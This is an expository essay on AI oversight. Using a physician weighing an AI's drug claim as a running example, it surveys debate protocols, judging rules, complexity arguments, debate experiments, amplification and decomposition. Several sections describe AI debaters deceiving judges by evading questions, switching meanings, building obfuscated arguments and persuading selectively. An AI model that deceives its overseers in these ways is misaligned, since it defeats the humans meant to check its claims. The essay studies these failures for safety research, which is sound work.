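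Barker points out that changing those standards can disrupt many other beliefs, because a person who gives up a rule of evidence must also give up every belief she holds only because of it. If the physician stopped requiring a mechanism or a trial, she would have to reconsider every treatment she had rejected for lack of one. Barker also describes a less disruptive response, which is to keep the rule in general but not follow it in the case at hand. On his account, how far she should go depends on whether she may still trust herself when she follows the rule, and on her experience with those who follow the other one. A physician who has never worked with such a system can reasonably keep her standard, but keeping it is harder to justify if she has watched the system's unexplained predictions come true for ten years.

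### Arguing from the judge's premises

Alice could try to meet the physician's standard rather than change it. She might point out that the physician often prescribes an old painkiller although nobody fully understands how it works. The physician may answer that trials have shown the painkiller to be effective. Alice would then know that, on reflection, the physician accepts either a mechanism or a trial as evidence. A small trial of the kidney drug, if one exists, would now be a better argument than a million more records. By citing it, Alice would give the physician a reason in Lynch and Silva's sense, even if the system itself would put little weight on a small trial.

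The method has a serious drawback when the judge's premises are wrong. Suppose the physician mistakenly believes that the drug never reaches the kidney. Bob needs only to remind her of this to make an argument that is flawless by her standards. Alice can correct the mistake if the physician accepts evidence against it, such as a laboratory test that finds the drug in kidney tissue. If the physician's other beliefs all support the mistake, Alice cannot correct it. A debater who knows the judge's beliefs well can look for such errors and build a case on them.

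Even when none of the premises are false, the physician loses information. Lugg notes that retreating to common ground conflicts with the duty to take into account everything one considers relevant. The system may have detected real signs in the half-million records that the drug works, but Alice must leave them out if the physician doesn't accept such signs as evidence. At best, arguing from the physician's premises leads to the verdict she would reach if she thought through everything she accepts and learned every fact she would recognise as relevant. That verdict may be much better than her initial opinion but still fall well short of the system's knowledge, which was the reason for consulting it.

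### Judging the debaters instead of the argument

So far the physician has understood the arguments and disputed their weight. On harder questions, she may not be able to follow them. To rule out the influence of healthier patients, Alice might use a statistical technique that the physician has never studied, and Bob might reply that the technique does not apply. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice facing two rival experts can have good reason to trust one more than the other.

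Goldman distinguishes two ways in which an argument can help a novice. The novice has direct justification if she has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. She often can't get this, because expert arguments contain "esoteric" statements whose truth she cannot assess. But the way the experts argue may give her indirect justification, which is a reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a conclusion, even if she doesn't have those reasons herself. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal whenever the other presents evidence, while the second leaves the first's evidence unanswered. Goldman calls the first expert's advantage dialectical superiority. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but she may infer that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

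A skilled persuader can fake the signs of expertise. Goldman concedes that quick and smooth replies are poor evidence, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay highly for it, as in adversarial trials. Training AI debaters to win creates the same incentive to appear convincing. Ignoring style and counting unanswered points doesn't help much either, because a language model can always produce something that looks like a rebuttal. A novice who can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one may therefore never see a point go unanswered.

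Goldman's inference also changes when the debaters are two copies of one system. They have the same expertise, so a better performance can't show that one knows more. Alice may do better because the truth is easier to defend, which was the original hope for debate, or because she spoke last or her answer suited the judge's expectations. The physician needs evidence that truth is usually the reason, and she can't get it from watching one debate.

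Besides the arguments themselves, Goldman lists other sources of evidence about whom to trust. One is the number of experts on each side, but he shows that an additional expert counts only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. A hundred copies of the same AI are much like these followers, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. Credentials are a related source, because they record the approval of other experts.

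A source's interests also affect how much to trust it. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In a debate, both sides have an equally strong interest in winning, so the physician has reason to discount both but not to prefer either.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. A novice can check them because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for everyone later. His example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is right, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see. People can also watch a patient recover or a spacecraft land on the moon, and there are so many ways to fail at such feats that luck is an unlikely explanation.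 Alice and Bob share a track record, so it can't help the physician choose between them, but it may be a reason to trust the system's answer when someone asks it directly.

### Deferring to a more reliable system

A physician who trusts the system's direct answer no longer has to settle the dispute about standards of evidence. She can still think unexplained patterns are weak evidence and believe the system because it has usually been right. Lange sets out the argument for deferring in this way. If a source is reliably better than you at some kind of question, adopting its answers will make you right most often. Mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate, unless you have information the source lacks.

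Suppose the system gets ten out of a hundred yes-or-no questions wrong and the physician gets twenty wrong. If they never get the same question wrong, they disagree on thirty questions, and the system is right on twenty of those. If they get some of the same questions wrong, the system is right in an even larger share of their disagreements. The physician should therefore expect to be wrong at least two thirds of the time when they disagree, however convincing she finds her own reasons in each case.

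For this to justify deference, someone must have checked the answers to the hundred questions by means the physician accepts, such as trials, and the new question must resemble those hundred. The system must report what its analysis supports rather than what will please or persuade her. She must also be unable to tell in advance in which disagreements she would be right. If all this holds, her distrust of the system's methods is a poor reason to reject its answer.

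The case against deference starts from the fact that a general record may be a poor guide to a particular dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks he and Taylor are equally likely to be right about whether global warming is happening, because both know the basic facts about expert opinion. But he is 95% sure that if Taylor denied it, she would be the one in error. The physician likewise needs the system's record in disagreements like this one. Unexplained patterns might make up only three of the hundred questions, and the system could have been wrong about all three.

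Lange adds that users may assume a successful system has already considered whatever they know. The physician, for example, might know that several hospitals changed their kidney test halfway through the period, which the records don't show. An AI also may not show doubt as a human expert would, so its mistakes are harder to notice. If the physician gives up her own reasons and gets only a number in return, she has no basis for questioning the next number. Experts who always defer can eventually lose the skill to recognise an error.

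Lange proposes that users defer to the system by default unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify even for default deference. Medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical testing come closest.

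This argument also depends on the physician being able to recognise the exceptions. If she overrides the system whenever she feels strongly, and her strong feelings don't coincide with its mistakes, she will do worse than if she had deferred. The hospital could look back at the yes-or-no cases in which she overrode the system and count how often she was right. If she was right more than half the time, that would support keeping her judgment in the process; if less than half, it would support deference, at least for questions of that kind. For questions that nobody can check, the argument for deference depends on the system's reliability carrying over from easier questions, and the argument against it depends on her ability to spot errors carrying over.

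### Persuasive but unreliable AI

An AI system can also be persuasive without being reliable. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that problems in training make it plausible that such AI will not be reliably truthful. The main harm it identifies is what philosophers call undercutting defeat. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses her reason to think the wall is red, even though she has not learned that it is another colour. Similarly, someone who learns that an AI could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite conclusion loses the support its argument gave her.

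This problem affects careful listeners as well as careless ones. While a careless listener will believe some false claims, a careful one will notice that she would have been convinced whether or not the claims were true, and may then have to abandon true beliefs that she formed by listening to good arguments. If persuasive AI is common and she can't tell where an argument came from, she will also doubt arguments by people. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* adds that such systems could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe.

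Such a system can persuade without lying. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that AI persuasion will often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, though it presents this only as an impression. It also expresses doubt that truth will generally win out, and notes that one AI may be unable to catch another's lies.

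The danger depends on how far persuasiveness diverges from truthfulness. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, interprets recent research as showing that AI is about as persuasive as people in many contexts, and considers some of the fears overblown. McKenna worries most that a few powerful actors could use persuasive AI to gain dominance. A debate opponent offers little protection against this if the same actor controls both debaters and what they may say.

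If the debaters are truly opposed, Bob's attacks on Alice's case give the physician some protection, as long as true claims survive such attacks more often than false ones. The physician can rely less on the debaters when she can check the reasoning herself. If she has checked every step of a mathematical proof, it supports its conclusion no matter who wrote it. But a single omitted fact could overturn an argument from patient records, even if she has checked every step.

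## The debate game and the rule for naming a winner

An opponent's attacks protect a judge only if true claims survive them more often than false ones. The 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on this. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they think experiments must test in each setting. They designed the game so that, wherever the claim holds, two debaters who care only about winning will both do best by being honest.

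The debaters don't have to disagree. If Alice has given the best answer, Bob may give it too, so neither is forced to defend a falsehood the way a lawyer sometimes is. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. If both were rewarded for behaving honestly, they could collect the reward by telling lies that agree, because the judge has no independent test of honesty.

Irving and colleagues hope that in equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by playing differently, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training gets close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting AI is about as capable as one trained without safeguards. Either of the last two hopes could fail even if lying is hard.

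### Following one line of argument

The full case for a holiday in Alaska is a tree in which every point branches into all the possible replies, and every reply into all the possible answers, so no judge could read it all. In a debate she sees a single path through the tree, and Irving and colleagues argue that this is enough if strong opponents chose the path. They compare it to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but she can watch two equally strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end. If the move had been a mistake, the opponent would probably have exploited it. She would learn much less from a game against a weak opponent.

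If the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to find the best of thousands, because if Alice named an inferior one, Bob would win by naming a better one.

To keep the path short, the rule requires Bob to refute only one of Alice's points, however many she makes. Human judges may find this strange, because competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. If Alice makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Bob exposes the misleading one, the judge should rule for Bob but may still be swayed by the moving one. The rule also works badly for arguments that combine many weak signs, such as the AI's case for the kidney drug, because Bob can always point out that any one sign is weak. Irving and colleagues suggest making Alice state her confidence in each point, so that Bob wins only by showing that she was overconfident. They add that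 people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### What the complexity result proves

The theoretical support for debate comes from computational complexity, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows like, for example, the square or cube of the size, rather than doubling with every added item. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that never makes a mistake, and ask which problems the judge can settle with different kinds of help.

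Working alone, the judge can settle the problems in a class called P. If one AI gives her a solution to check, she can settle those in NP. For example, seating two hundred wedding guests so that no enemies share a table may be very hard, but checking a finished plan is easy. When a second AI can reply, Alice wins if she can make some statement that withstands every possible reply from Bob, which is harder than passing one check. Each further exchange adds another layer of this kind. If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and almost certainly much more.

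Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to the upper one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have had no error to point to. A range up to 10^100, which no computer could search number by number, would take only about 333 rounds.

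The judge in this debate adds pairs of figures and tests one number, without counting the primes herself. She believes the total because Bob would have exposed an error. That inference requires Bob to know which half is wrong. If he knew only that the total was off by one, and had to guess a half each time, he would find the error about once in a million debates. If Alice could not find it either, her false count would be an obfuscated argument. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore call their complexity results analogies, and later researchers have tried to prove theorems that require less work from honest debaters.

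Two debaters can use the halving method to check a long simulation if each step has only one correct outcome. But if the steps involve random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable, and Bob has no faulty step to show the judge.

### Guessing digits from a few pixels

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters saw the whole image. Each announced a digit, one true and one false, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, and the debater whose digit the judge then considered more likely won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even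 though the dishonest one could pick the most promising of nine false digits. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2% and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

These figures depended heavily on the rules. When the liar did not have to announce a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrongly, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which made it easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater could not show the black gap in the stroke that would have disproved the 8.

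The experiment compared chosen pixels with random ones, so it could not show whether a single AI would have helped as much as two. A recent rework added consultancy, in which a single AI chooses what the judge sees, and used three sets of images, each in two versions. The judge saw four of an image's 36 squares. When the judge had learned only from random squares, a consultant that searched harder for persuasive squares claimed the wrong answer more often, because some rare combinations fooled the judge. Adding an opposing debater largely prevented this. At full strength, the first debater's own answer was right more often than the consultant's on all six versions, by between 4.8 and 22.9 percentage points. But averaging the judge's opinion over all possible random selections worked nearly as well as debate, which never beat that average by more than 2.9 points.

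The rework also trained new judges on the protocol they would judge and showed them which answer each AI was defending. On handwritten digits, the judge then reached 94.4% accuracy with a consultant, about 94% in two-turn debates, and 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. The best policy these judges found was to mostly believe the first AI's claim but penalise it when the squares exposed a lie. Debate had helped the untrained judges by keeping the debaters away from the judges' blind spots, and training removed most of those blind spots.

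This is weak evidence against debate on harder questions. A judge can usually guess the right digit from a few random squares, but can rarely answer a question about a book from a few random lines. These judges were also limited more by missing evidence than by computing power, so the kind of help the complexity result describes was of little use to them.

One scoring rule in the rework failed because it let the second debater announce the same digit as the first. The rule scored each debater by how far the judge preferred its digit, so once both had announced a 7, neither could raise its score by choosing which squares to reveal. Judges who could not see the announcements were right only 58% of the time, about as often as with random squares. When the second debater had to wait until all the squares were visible before naming a digit, a judge trained on two-turn debates reached 88%.

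### Voting for what seems true

The judge in the prime-counting debate follows a rule under which Alice loses if her last figure is wrong, rather than asking herself which total is more likely. The complexity result lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem. A person told to reward "the most useful true thing" has no such rule, and would naturally follow the instruction by voting for the answer that now seems true.

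Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, argues that this is a poor way to train debaters. In the example, two debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Alice says the total is 92. Bob says it is 91, with 50 in the first half of the list and 41 in the second. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but she cannot tell whether the first half adds up to 50. At the start of training, both debaters make so many mistakes that she has no good reason to believe either one's figures. Even proof that Alice made an error would not show that 91 is right. Bob therefore gains nothing by splitting the sum, although training should teach him to do this.

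The problem late in training is that the judge can trust Alice too much. If Alice answers first and has learned to choose the right answer, the judge will come to believe her and discount Bob's objections, assuming he has only wrong answers left to choose from. Alice could then begin to make mistakes and still win.

Demski tries two repairs. The judge could treat every statement as true until someone answers it, and then as false unless that answer is itself answered. Under this rule, whoever speaks last wins. Or she could rule against the first debater to say something she recognises as false, and vote for what seems true if nobody does. But Bob has now offered three figures that might prove wrong, and Alice only one. Alice's best move is to repeat that the answer is 92, call Bob a liar and explain nothing, because the judge cannot add up the list to catch her.

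OpenAI's researchers saw similar behaviour in debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from late 2019 in which debaters argued over tricky physics questions before non-expert judges. When the debaters could write freely, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept restating the most attractive part of their case.

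### When silence counts as agreement

Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, answered Demski the next day. He said the judge should take into account how much of the debate remains. If no time is left, she gives her best guess. If there is time for a further debate of length N and nobody has challenged a statement, she should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of that length. If someone does challenge it, the debaters argue only about that statement, and whoever wins that argument wins the whole debate.

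Under this rule, Alice can no longer win the addition debate by saying nothing. A debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies their own nor challenges their opponent's, and the judge accepts Bob's figures of 50 and 41 unless Alice disputes one. If the list has eight numbers and she disputes the 50, Bob gives the sums of the two pairs in the first half. If she disputes one of those sums, the judge adds that pair herself.

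People who tried the 2018 game with photographs already relied on this kind of inference. One debater had to convince a judge that a hidden picture showed a cat, the other that it showed a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Alice might say that a certain spot was green without revealing it. If Bob knew it was false, he could win by revealing that pixel, so he conceded the point by not revealing it. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult in these games, though they played them only informally.

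The OpenAI team turned the idea into detailed rules. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and may object to the other's. The debater who made the claim then concedes or challenges each objection. The next round covers only one challenged objection. At the end, the judge decides the last, narrow dispute, reading earlier rounds only for context. She knows from the rules that exactly one debater is honest and that she may accept whatever both agree on.

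The assumption in that instruction may well be false, since both debaters could be lying. Barnes and colleagues reply that it need not be true. If an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge rules between two liars. But they had not worked out how the assumption would affect training, which starts with debaters who are far from their best strategy.

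Christiano acknowledged that early in training, unchallenged claims often could not have survived a challenge. Later, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging them. Two conflicting answers may both be defensible, and Christiano called how much she should conclude in that case "basically the open research question". The physician could easily face this situation. Throughout the debate, Alice might be able to defend the claim that the drug explains the pattern, and Bob the claim that doctors gave it to healthier patients.

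The end of a debate is also a problem, because debaters who know when it will come can make baseless claims in the last round and slightly better-supported ones in the round before. Demski suggested ending debates at random. Christiano answered that a judge with no time left should doubt anything she cannot see for herself, so "probably 91" would beat a confident 91 that nobody can check. That is sensible, but if she doubts the last step, she must also doubt every claim that rests on it, and a long debate may leave her with little confidence in the answer.

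In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy defended the judge who simply gives her honest opinion. On a yes-or-no question, the designers can assign each debater a side in advance, so that speaking first no longer suggests a debater is right. They can also first train the debaters on human debates, so that early arguments aren't worthless. Demski agreed that assigning sides removes much of the difficulty. But Kosoy was content with answers that an AI finds quickly and can then explain in full, whereas Christiano mainly wanted debate to settle questions whose full justification is too large for any person to read. On those questions, the judge has to give weight to what the debaters leave unchallenged.

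Demski later proposed scoring each statement separately in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and loses two if the opponent then rebuts it, while conceding loses no points. A false rebuttal is therefore worth trying only if the judge would accept an answer to it less than half the time. The judge assesses each statement on its merits, without assuming that either debater is honest. As a result, she can no longer accept huge calculations just because the opponent doesn't object, so Demski could argue only that the method would work for problems in NP, and was unsure about PSPACE. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski withdrew most of the case for the new scoring. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring.

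Many other rules are possible, and a good one may have little to do with what the judge finds convincing. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 genuine examples and the other has eight. The politician doesn't know who has more, and she has time to check only four from each, which both can easily supply. So she announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and rules for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the one with eight can form only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time.

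The ranking is irrelevant to wages, but it reveals who has more evidence to choose from. It works because the judge committed to it in advance, and because everyone accepts that the side with more examples is right. Finding a good rule can be harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists for a given debate is NP-complete. A random ranking also wouldn't help the physician, because the AI could offer her thousands of groups of patients in which the drug seemed to work, and she would suspect the same fault in all of them.

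### Claims that use concepts the judge lacks

Any of these rules can fail if the judge does not understand the statement she must rule on. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor's uniqueness follows from what Alice has accepted, and rule for Bob. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. It works because the judge can handle the words mechanically, and they doubted that most human concepts could be treated that way.

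Debaters can exploit ambiguous words even in school physics. One question in the OpenAI debates concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the water level rises. If it means the ice and the air together, the conclusion would follow, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions an earlier copy of the debater that does not know which meaning will be convenient later. The opponent can then show the judge any contradiction. The researchers found this promising in several practical cases, but thought a sufficiently evasive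 debater might still get around it.

In a harder case, an inventor shows a company director a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An engineer says perpetual motion is impossible, but the director has never heard of the principle. The inventor plugs in a lamp and it lights up, which greatly impresses the director. A defender of debate would have the engineer split the argument into parts: energy cannot come from nothing, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no endless source of it. The inventor must choose one to dispute. If he disputes the first, the engineer can point to the many experiments that have tested it, and they can continue until they disagree about the outcome of an experiment the director could run. She would then rule correctly without understanding why such machines are impossible.

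The objection is that no manageable number of experiments supports such a general principle unless the director already has some grasp of energy. Without the concept, she would have to consider every kind of machine separately, and the inventor could point out that the sun has shone for as long as anyone can remember. The engineer could cite the agreement of physicists, but an AI that knows more than any physicist may have no such authority to cite. Defenders reply that debate does not have to work for every gap between an AI and its judge, because developers could keep each new AI only a little ahead of its judge and use one trustworthy system to help judge the next. That would make the problem easier, provided that a small increase in ability does not bring a large change in concepts.

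The same dispute arises over a judge from the year 1800 who has to decide whether a visitor from the future played a video game that morning. Explaining electricity, computers and the internet to her might take years, but she does not need to understand them all. The visitor's opponent must choose one claim to attack, such as the claim that a wire can carry a signal, and the judge only has to decide whose account of it is more plausible. This makes the debate much shorter, but it still depends on her finding the true account more plausible, and in 1800 the idea that no such machine exists would have seemed very plausible.

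The difficulty is greatest when the judge's own theory is wrong. Two AI systems might both have found a deep mistake in accepted physics, but the one that argued within accepted physics would sound more sensible to her. Its opponent could begin with measurements that the old theory gets wrong, and introduce the new theory only when she wanted an explanation for them. This would work only if she had time to hear the whole argument and counted the measurements as evidence against the old theory rather than as faults in the instruments.

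## Splitting a claim into parts a person can judge

A judge may not have time to hear a whole argument, but she can usually check a small piece of it. Several proposals for scalable oversight split a hard claim into easier ones, and split those again, until a person can judge each remaining claim. Researchers call this decomposition. Factored cognition is the broader idea that many people or AI systems, each seeing only a small piece of a problem, can solve it together.

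Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. An official's overall impression may be far from right, and finding out how a design performs takes about ten years. Part of their decomposition looks like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful to passengers?
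  - Which costs less?
    - Which costs less to build?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - Which costs less to maintain?
  - What could go wrong with each?

### Three ways to use the tree

In iterated amplification, the official breaks the main question into smaller ones. She asks copies of an AI which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong, then combines their answers into a verdict. Developers train the AI to predict the verdicts reached this way, and the improved AI helps her with the next questions.

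At first the AI answers at random, so the official can answer only questions she needs no help with. Once the AI has learned to answer those, she can use it to answer questions that split into them, and the AI then learns to answer these too. Each round of training uses only one level of the tree of questions. If all goes well, the final AI gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of the official would give, although it may reach them in a completely different way.

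Christiano and colleagues trained an AI to answer questions by splitting them into parts, using five artificial tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a simple program split the questions, so the experiment did not test whether people can split real ones.

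In recursive reward modelling, an AI produces a complete piece of work, and a person scores it with help from AI systems already trained on narrower tasks. In the main example in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an AI writes a fantasy novel, and the helper systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. For the transport question, the AI would write a full recommendation, and the official would score it after reading her helpers' reports on costs and passengers. The reports have to cover everything that matters. If none of them covers noise, the AI may learn to recommend designs that are cheap and fast but far too loud. It is also an open question whether the helpers' mistakes grow from one level to the next.

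In recursive debate, the official follows a single branch of the argument. Suppose Alice recommends a tram and Bob recommends buses. Bob disputes Alice's claim that the tram costs less to build. Alice cites a cheap tram line in another city, and Bob replies that that line had no tunnel, while this one needs two. The official checks the plans for the other line, and whoever is right about whether it had a tunnel wins the debate.

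*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function will return a wrong value. The two AIs trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

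The official therefore has a different job in each method, even though the tree is the same. In amplification, she chooses the sub-questions and combines the answers. In recursive reward modelling, she scores a finished recommendation, and in debate, she settles one small dispute. Debate takes the least of her time, but it relies on Bob to find the branch where Alice went wrong.

### The person's own standard

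Nobody helps the official with the smallest questions, so her own standard of evidence decides them. If she thinks foreign building costs are no evidence of costs at home, Alice will lose any debate that depends on what a foreign tram cost to build. The official also has to use her judgment to combine the answers, because that involves values. She has to decide, for example, how much extra waiting time a cheaper system is worth. As *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts it, these methods "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail".

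Decomposition would give the physician some help with the kidney drug. A million copies of her could go through the half-million patient records, confirm the pattern at every hospital and look for signs that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. But each copy would still share her view that a pattern without a mechanism is weak evidence.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something: step-by-step reasoning, as in a calculation, and learning from many examples, as when a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems senses that an approach will go wrong. Decomposition suits step-by-step reasoning because each step can become a small question, but the physicist's sense may not break down into steps.

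### Universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a demanding test for whether a method captures everything an AI knows. Suppose the physician consults a team of herself and many AI copies, and the team gives the drug a 30% chance of working. She then learns that the AI's own analysis implies 90%. If she still expects 30% to be about right, and would likewise trust the team's estimate on every other question, the team's beliefs dominate the AI's from her point of view.

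The formal condition is that, for every quantity X,

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ]

Here 𝔼 is the physician's expectation, 𝔼₁ is the team's, and Φ is anything simple she might learn about what the team and the AI believe. In words, her best estimate of X is always whatever she expects the team's estimate to be, even after she hears the AI's estimate. A method is universal if, for any AI or other computation, a suitably powerful version of the method dominates that computation in this way.

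A universal method has to take account of a successful technique even if nobody can explain it. Suppose unexplained patterns had a good record in trials, and the physician would move towards 90% on learning this. A team that ignored that record and stayed at 30% would fail the test.

Some AI beliefs are easier for the team to match than others. If the AI reasons from a few general rules, the team can follow the reasoning, see that the rules explain past observations, and adopt them. If it simulates a room atom by atom, the team also has to work out which atoms make up a person and what that person is doing. Christiano worried most about opaque methods that "just work", which may have no clear argument behind them.

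A weakness of the test is that its result depends on who applies it. A physician who would never accept an unexplained pattern, whatever its record, might trust a team that ignored all such patterns. The team would pass her test while leaving much of what the AI knew unused. Christiano acknowledged this, and noted that a debate judged by someone else cannot be universal from your point of view unless you think the judge knows everything you know. He hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, but added that philosophers had worked on that idea for a long time without making enough progress.

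### Judging the assumptions instead of the conclusion

Another of Christiano's proposals, which he called learning the prior, deals directly with knowledge learned from examples. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains it using a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network trained on them may learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and then fail on a picture of a husky on grass. People would find that rule absurd, even if they had never heard of huskies.

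Under the proposal, an AI searches for a written guide to dog breeds instead. It scores each guide, z, by

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the guide. The second adds up, over all the labelled photographs, how probable people would consider the correct label y for photograph x if they used the guide. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs as well as the rule about white pixels and is much more plausible, so it scores higher. People then use the highest-scoring guide to label some new photographs, and a model trained to imitate them labels the rest. Each judgment is about the guide or one photograph, so no one has to study the whole collection.

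The physician could use this method without first agreeing that unexplained patterns are good evidence. Suppose again that trials have confirmed forty out of fifty unexplained patterns for other drugs. Under one guide, such patterns are right 80% of the time, and under another, 20%. If the fifty cases are independent, these results are 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times as probable under the first guide as under the second. Even if she had considered the first guide a million times less plausible before seeing the trials, it would now be about a trillion times more plausible than the second. She only has to accept the trial results and agree on how probable each guide makes them.

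That sum is easy to do without AI, but the proposal is meant for guides with thousands of rules about which patterns to trust, based on more cases than anyone could read. Writing such a guide is the main difficulty. Barnes doubts that words can efficiently convey what a network knows about images, let alone about how proteins fold. An alternative is to give people the network itself with notes on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". A blind person could then identify a husky by reading which detectors respond. But the notes have to be accurate, and someone might mistakenly label a snow detector "husky". *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats the form of the guide as the central issue.

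Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are, which is why they need science, and that nobody knows how to judge thousands of connected claims at once. Barnes replied that people with AI assistance have no better starting point than their own considered judgment. If they came to think the network's judgment was better, they could adopt it. They could also compare two versions of a guide, which is easier than giving one a probability. This reply is reasonable for a guide a person can read. For a longer one, Barnes suggests exploring it through debate or amplification, so the proposal would again depend on splitting questions into small parts.

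### One judge for each step

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested decomposition with people and no AI. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw just one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Under the aggregation rule, the main claim passed only if every step passed.

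Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 of these arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. After seeing the results, the researchers chose settings for the method that kept mistaken acceptances rare. With those settings, it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, which would make acceptance strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10. With a different setting, it accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones, a ratio of only 1.4. The judges disagreed so widely about single steps that the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates.

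Requiring every step to pass also means rejecting more true claims as arguments get longer. If judges correctly pass a sound step nine times in ten, they will accept a true claim with five steps 59% of the time, and one with thirty steps only 4% of the time. Ought hoped that larger trees would make each step simpler and so easier to judge, but this experiment used trees of at most two levels.

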